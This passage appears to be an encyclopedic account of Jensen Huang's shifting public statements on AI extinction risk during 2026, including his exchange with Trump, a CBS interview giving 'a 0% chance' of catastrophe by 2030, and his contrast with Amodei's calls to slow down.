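Journalists disagreed about whether Huang accepted the word "hoax". Stanciuc wrote that Huang agreed with the president. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump he agrees* went further, saying in its headline that he agreed the doomsayers were perpetrating a hoax. It quoted him as telling Trump, "you saw through all of that". Dina (2026) wrote in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he did not adopt the word. These accounts are compatible if Huang praised Trump's judgement without repeating "hoax" himself. Listeners would have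 thought he was on Trump's side, and he was talking to a president whose decisions affect how many chips Nvidia can sell.

Huang was more careful in the rest of the interview. Scribner reports that he credited Coxon with "great courage" and said people should take whistleblowers' warnings seriously. He rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", but advised companies to pause or pace themselves if their leaders felt things were "out of control". According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), he also thought the panic was creating a false choice, which fits his January claim that fast progress and safety go together.

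After the call, Trump said on 19 September that he would create an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and appoint an AI "czar", but he named nobody and gave no timetable. He had already rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI.

### The "0%" interview

On 18 September, CBS News released an excerpt from its interview with Huang, and it broadcast the whole interview two days later. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reported that he considered predictions of humanity's destruction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reported that Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, and that the industry should put its engineering effort into safety and verification instead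 of scaring people.

Dina contrasted this with Huang's advice to companies that felt out of control, which the article dated to August or "weeks earlier". Huang gave that advice at the All-In Summit, four days before CBS released its excerpt, and Dina's own site, The Next Web, had reported it on 15 September. Huang therefore made both statements in the same week rather than hardening his position over several weeks, and he may well have seen no conflict between them.

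According to Dina, Huang told CBS that the industry should move at full speed, whatever anybody else does, which Dina calls the opposite of telling companies to pace themselves. But Huang also told CBS that the industry should move as quickly as possible "but not faster than we should", and that compromising on safety "can't happen". Together, his remarks amount to saying that companies should go fast unless they are losing control.

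But company leaders had just said they needed to slow down. Pachocki had said that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and Amodei had said that safety work was falling behind. Huang's advice was that a company should slow down when its own leaders think it is going too fast, and these leaders were following it. Yet he told CBS that the people stirring up fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He might reply that he objected only to talk of the world ending, not to a company slowing itself down. That position would be consistent, but it would leave him with much less to disagree with in Amodei's essay.

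In January, Huang had said that the doomers wanted regulations that would suffocate start-ups. Now he accused the companies of wanting relief from existing laws, telling viewers to "read between the lines" because the companies were "not asking for more laws". Much like Trump, he thought governments should apply current law before writing new rules for AI.

Hong doesn't say which laws Huang had in mind. Huang may have meant competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, as a joint slowdown might require. OpenAI had also supported a limit on AI companies' liability in Illinois, and the bill that leaked from Anthropic a month later would have overridden some state laws. The accusation therefore had some basis. But it is wrong to say the companies wanted only to escape the law, because Amodei was also asking for new rules, including independent evaluators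 who would check companies against common safety standards.

A few days later Huang spoke at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), he said "Enough predictions" and added that predictions of doom "are hurtful". His own figure of 0% was also a prediction. He had already used the word "hurtful" on No Priors.

### What had changed since January

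The table compares what Huang said on No Priors with his later statements.

| Subject | January | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the world | A "science fiction narrative" | "Complete nonsense" (July); "a 0% chance" in 2030 (September) |
| What the doomers get right | "A lot of very sensible things" | Guard rails matter (spring); safety concerns are legitimate (September) |
| Their motives | He can't guess, but chief executives advocate for themselves | Fundraising and regulatory capture (March); trying to help (spring); "ulterior reasons" (September) |
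| What they want from government | Rules that suffocate start-ups | Rules to their advantage (July); relief from existing laws (September) |
| Speed | Advancing quickly is one of the best ways to keep people safe | As fast as possible, but no faster than is safe (September) |

Huang's language about extinction hardened the most, but it is less clear whether his beliefs did. His biographer had said before the podcast that Huang saw zero risk in developing superintelligence, so the 0% estimate may be an old opinion stated more bluntly. The estimate also covers only the next few years. In January he had put god AI on a "biblical" timescale, and someone who thinks only such a machine could end the world would naturally rule out that outcome for 2030.

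Huang later repeated his January concession in a weaker form. He no longer said that doomers made a lot of sensible points, but he told CBS that concerns about safety were legitimate, and he praised a man who had accused two of Nvidia's biggest customers of gambling with people's lives. He seems to accept warnings about particular faults in AI systems but reject any suggestion that those faults could together cause a catastrophe.

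Huang was least consistent about the motives of the doomers. In March he said they were raising money, a few weeks later that they were trying to be helpful, and in September that they were acting for ulterior reasons. He may have been describing different people, but he rarely named anyone, so nobody could check whether he meant the same people each time.

No evidence connects any of these changes to the criticism Huang received in January. The September interviews had a much more obvious cause, since other company leaders had just called for a slowdown and journalists were asking him about it.

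### October and November

By October, Hong was describing Huang in Fortune as the biggest foil to AI doomerism. That description fits the autumn better than January, when Huang was one of several executives complaining about negativity. After 12 September, he was almost alone among the industry's most powerful leaders in publicly opposing the doomers, while the big laboratories asked for more time.

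In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing principles for AI legislation and describing steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they are willing or legally required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

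He presented this as a view he had held since his early years in AI, so it was probably not aimed at Huang, but it still applies to the argument about numbers. If the danger depends on what companies and governments do, 0% and a fixed 10% are both poor answers because they leave those choices out. Huang's advice to put more engineers on safety would also make little sense if their work could not change the odds.
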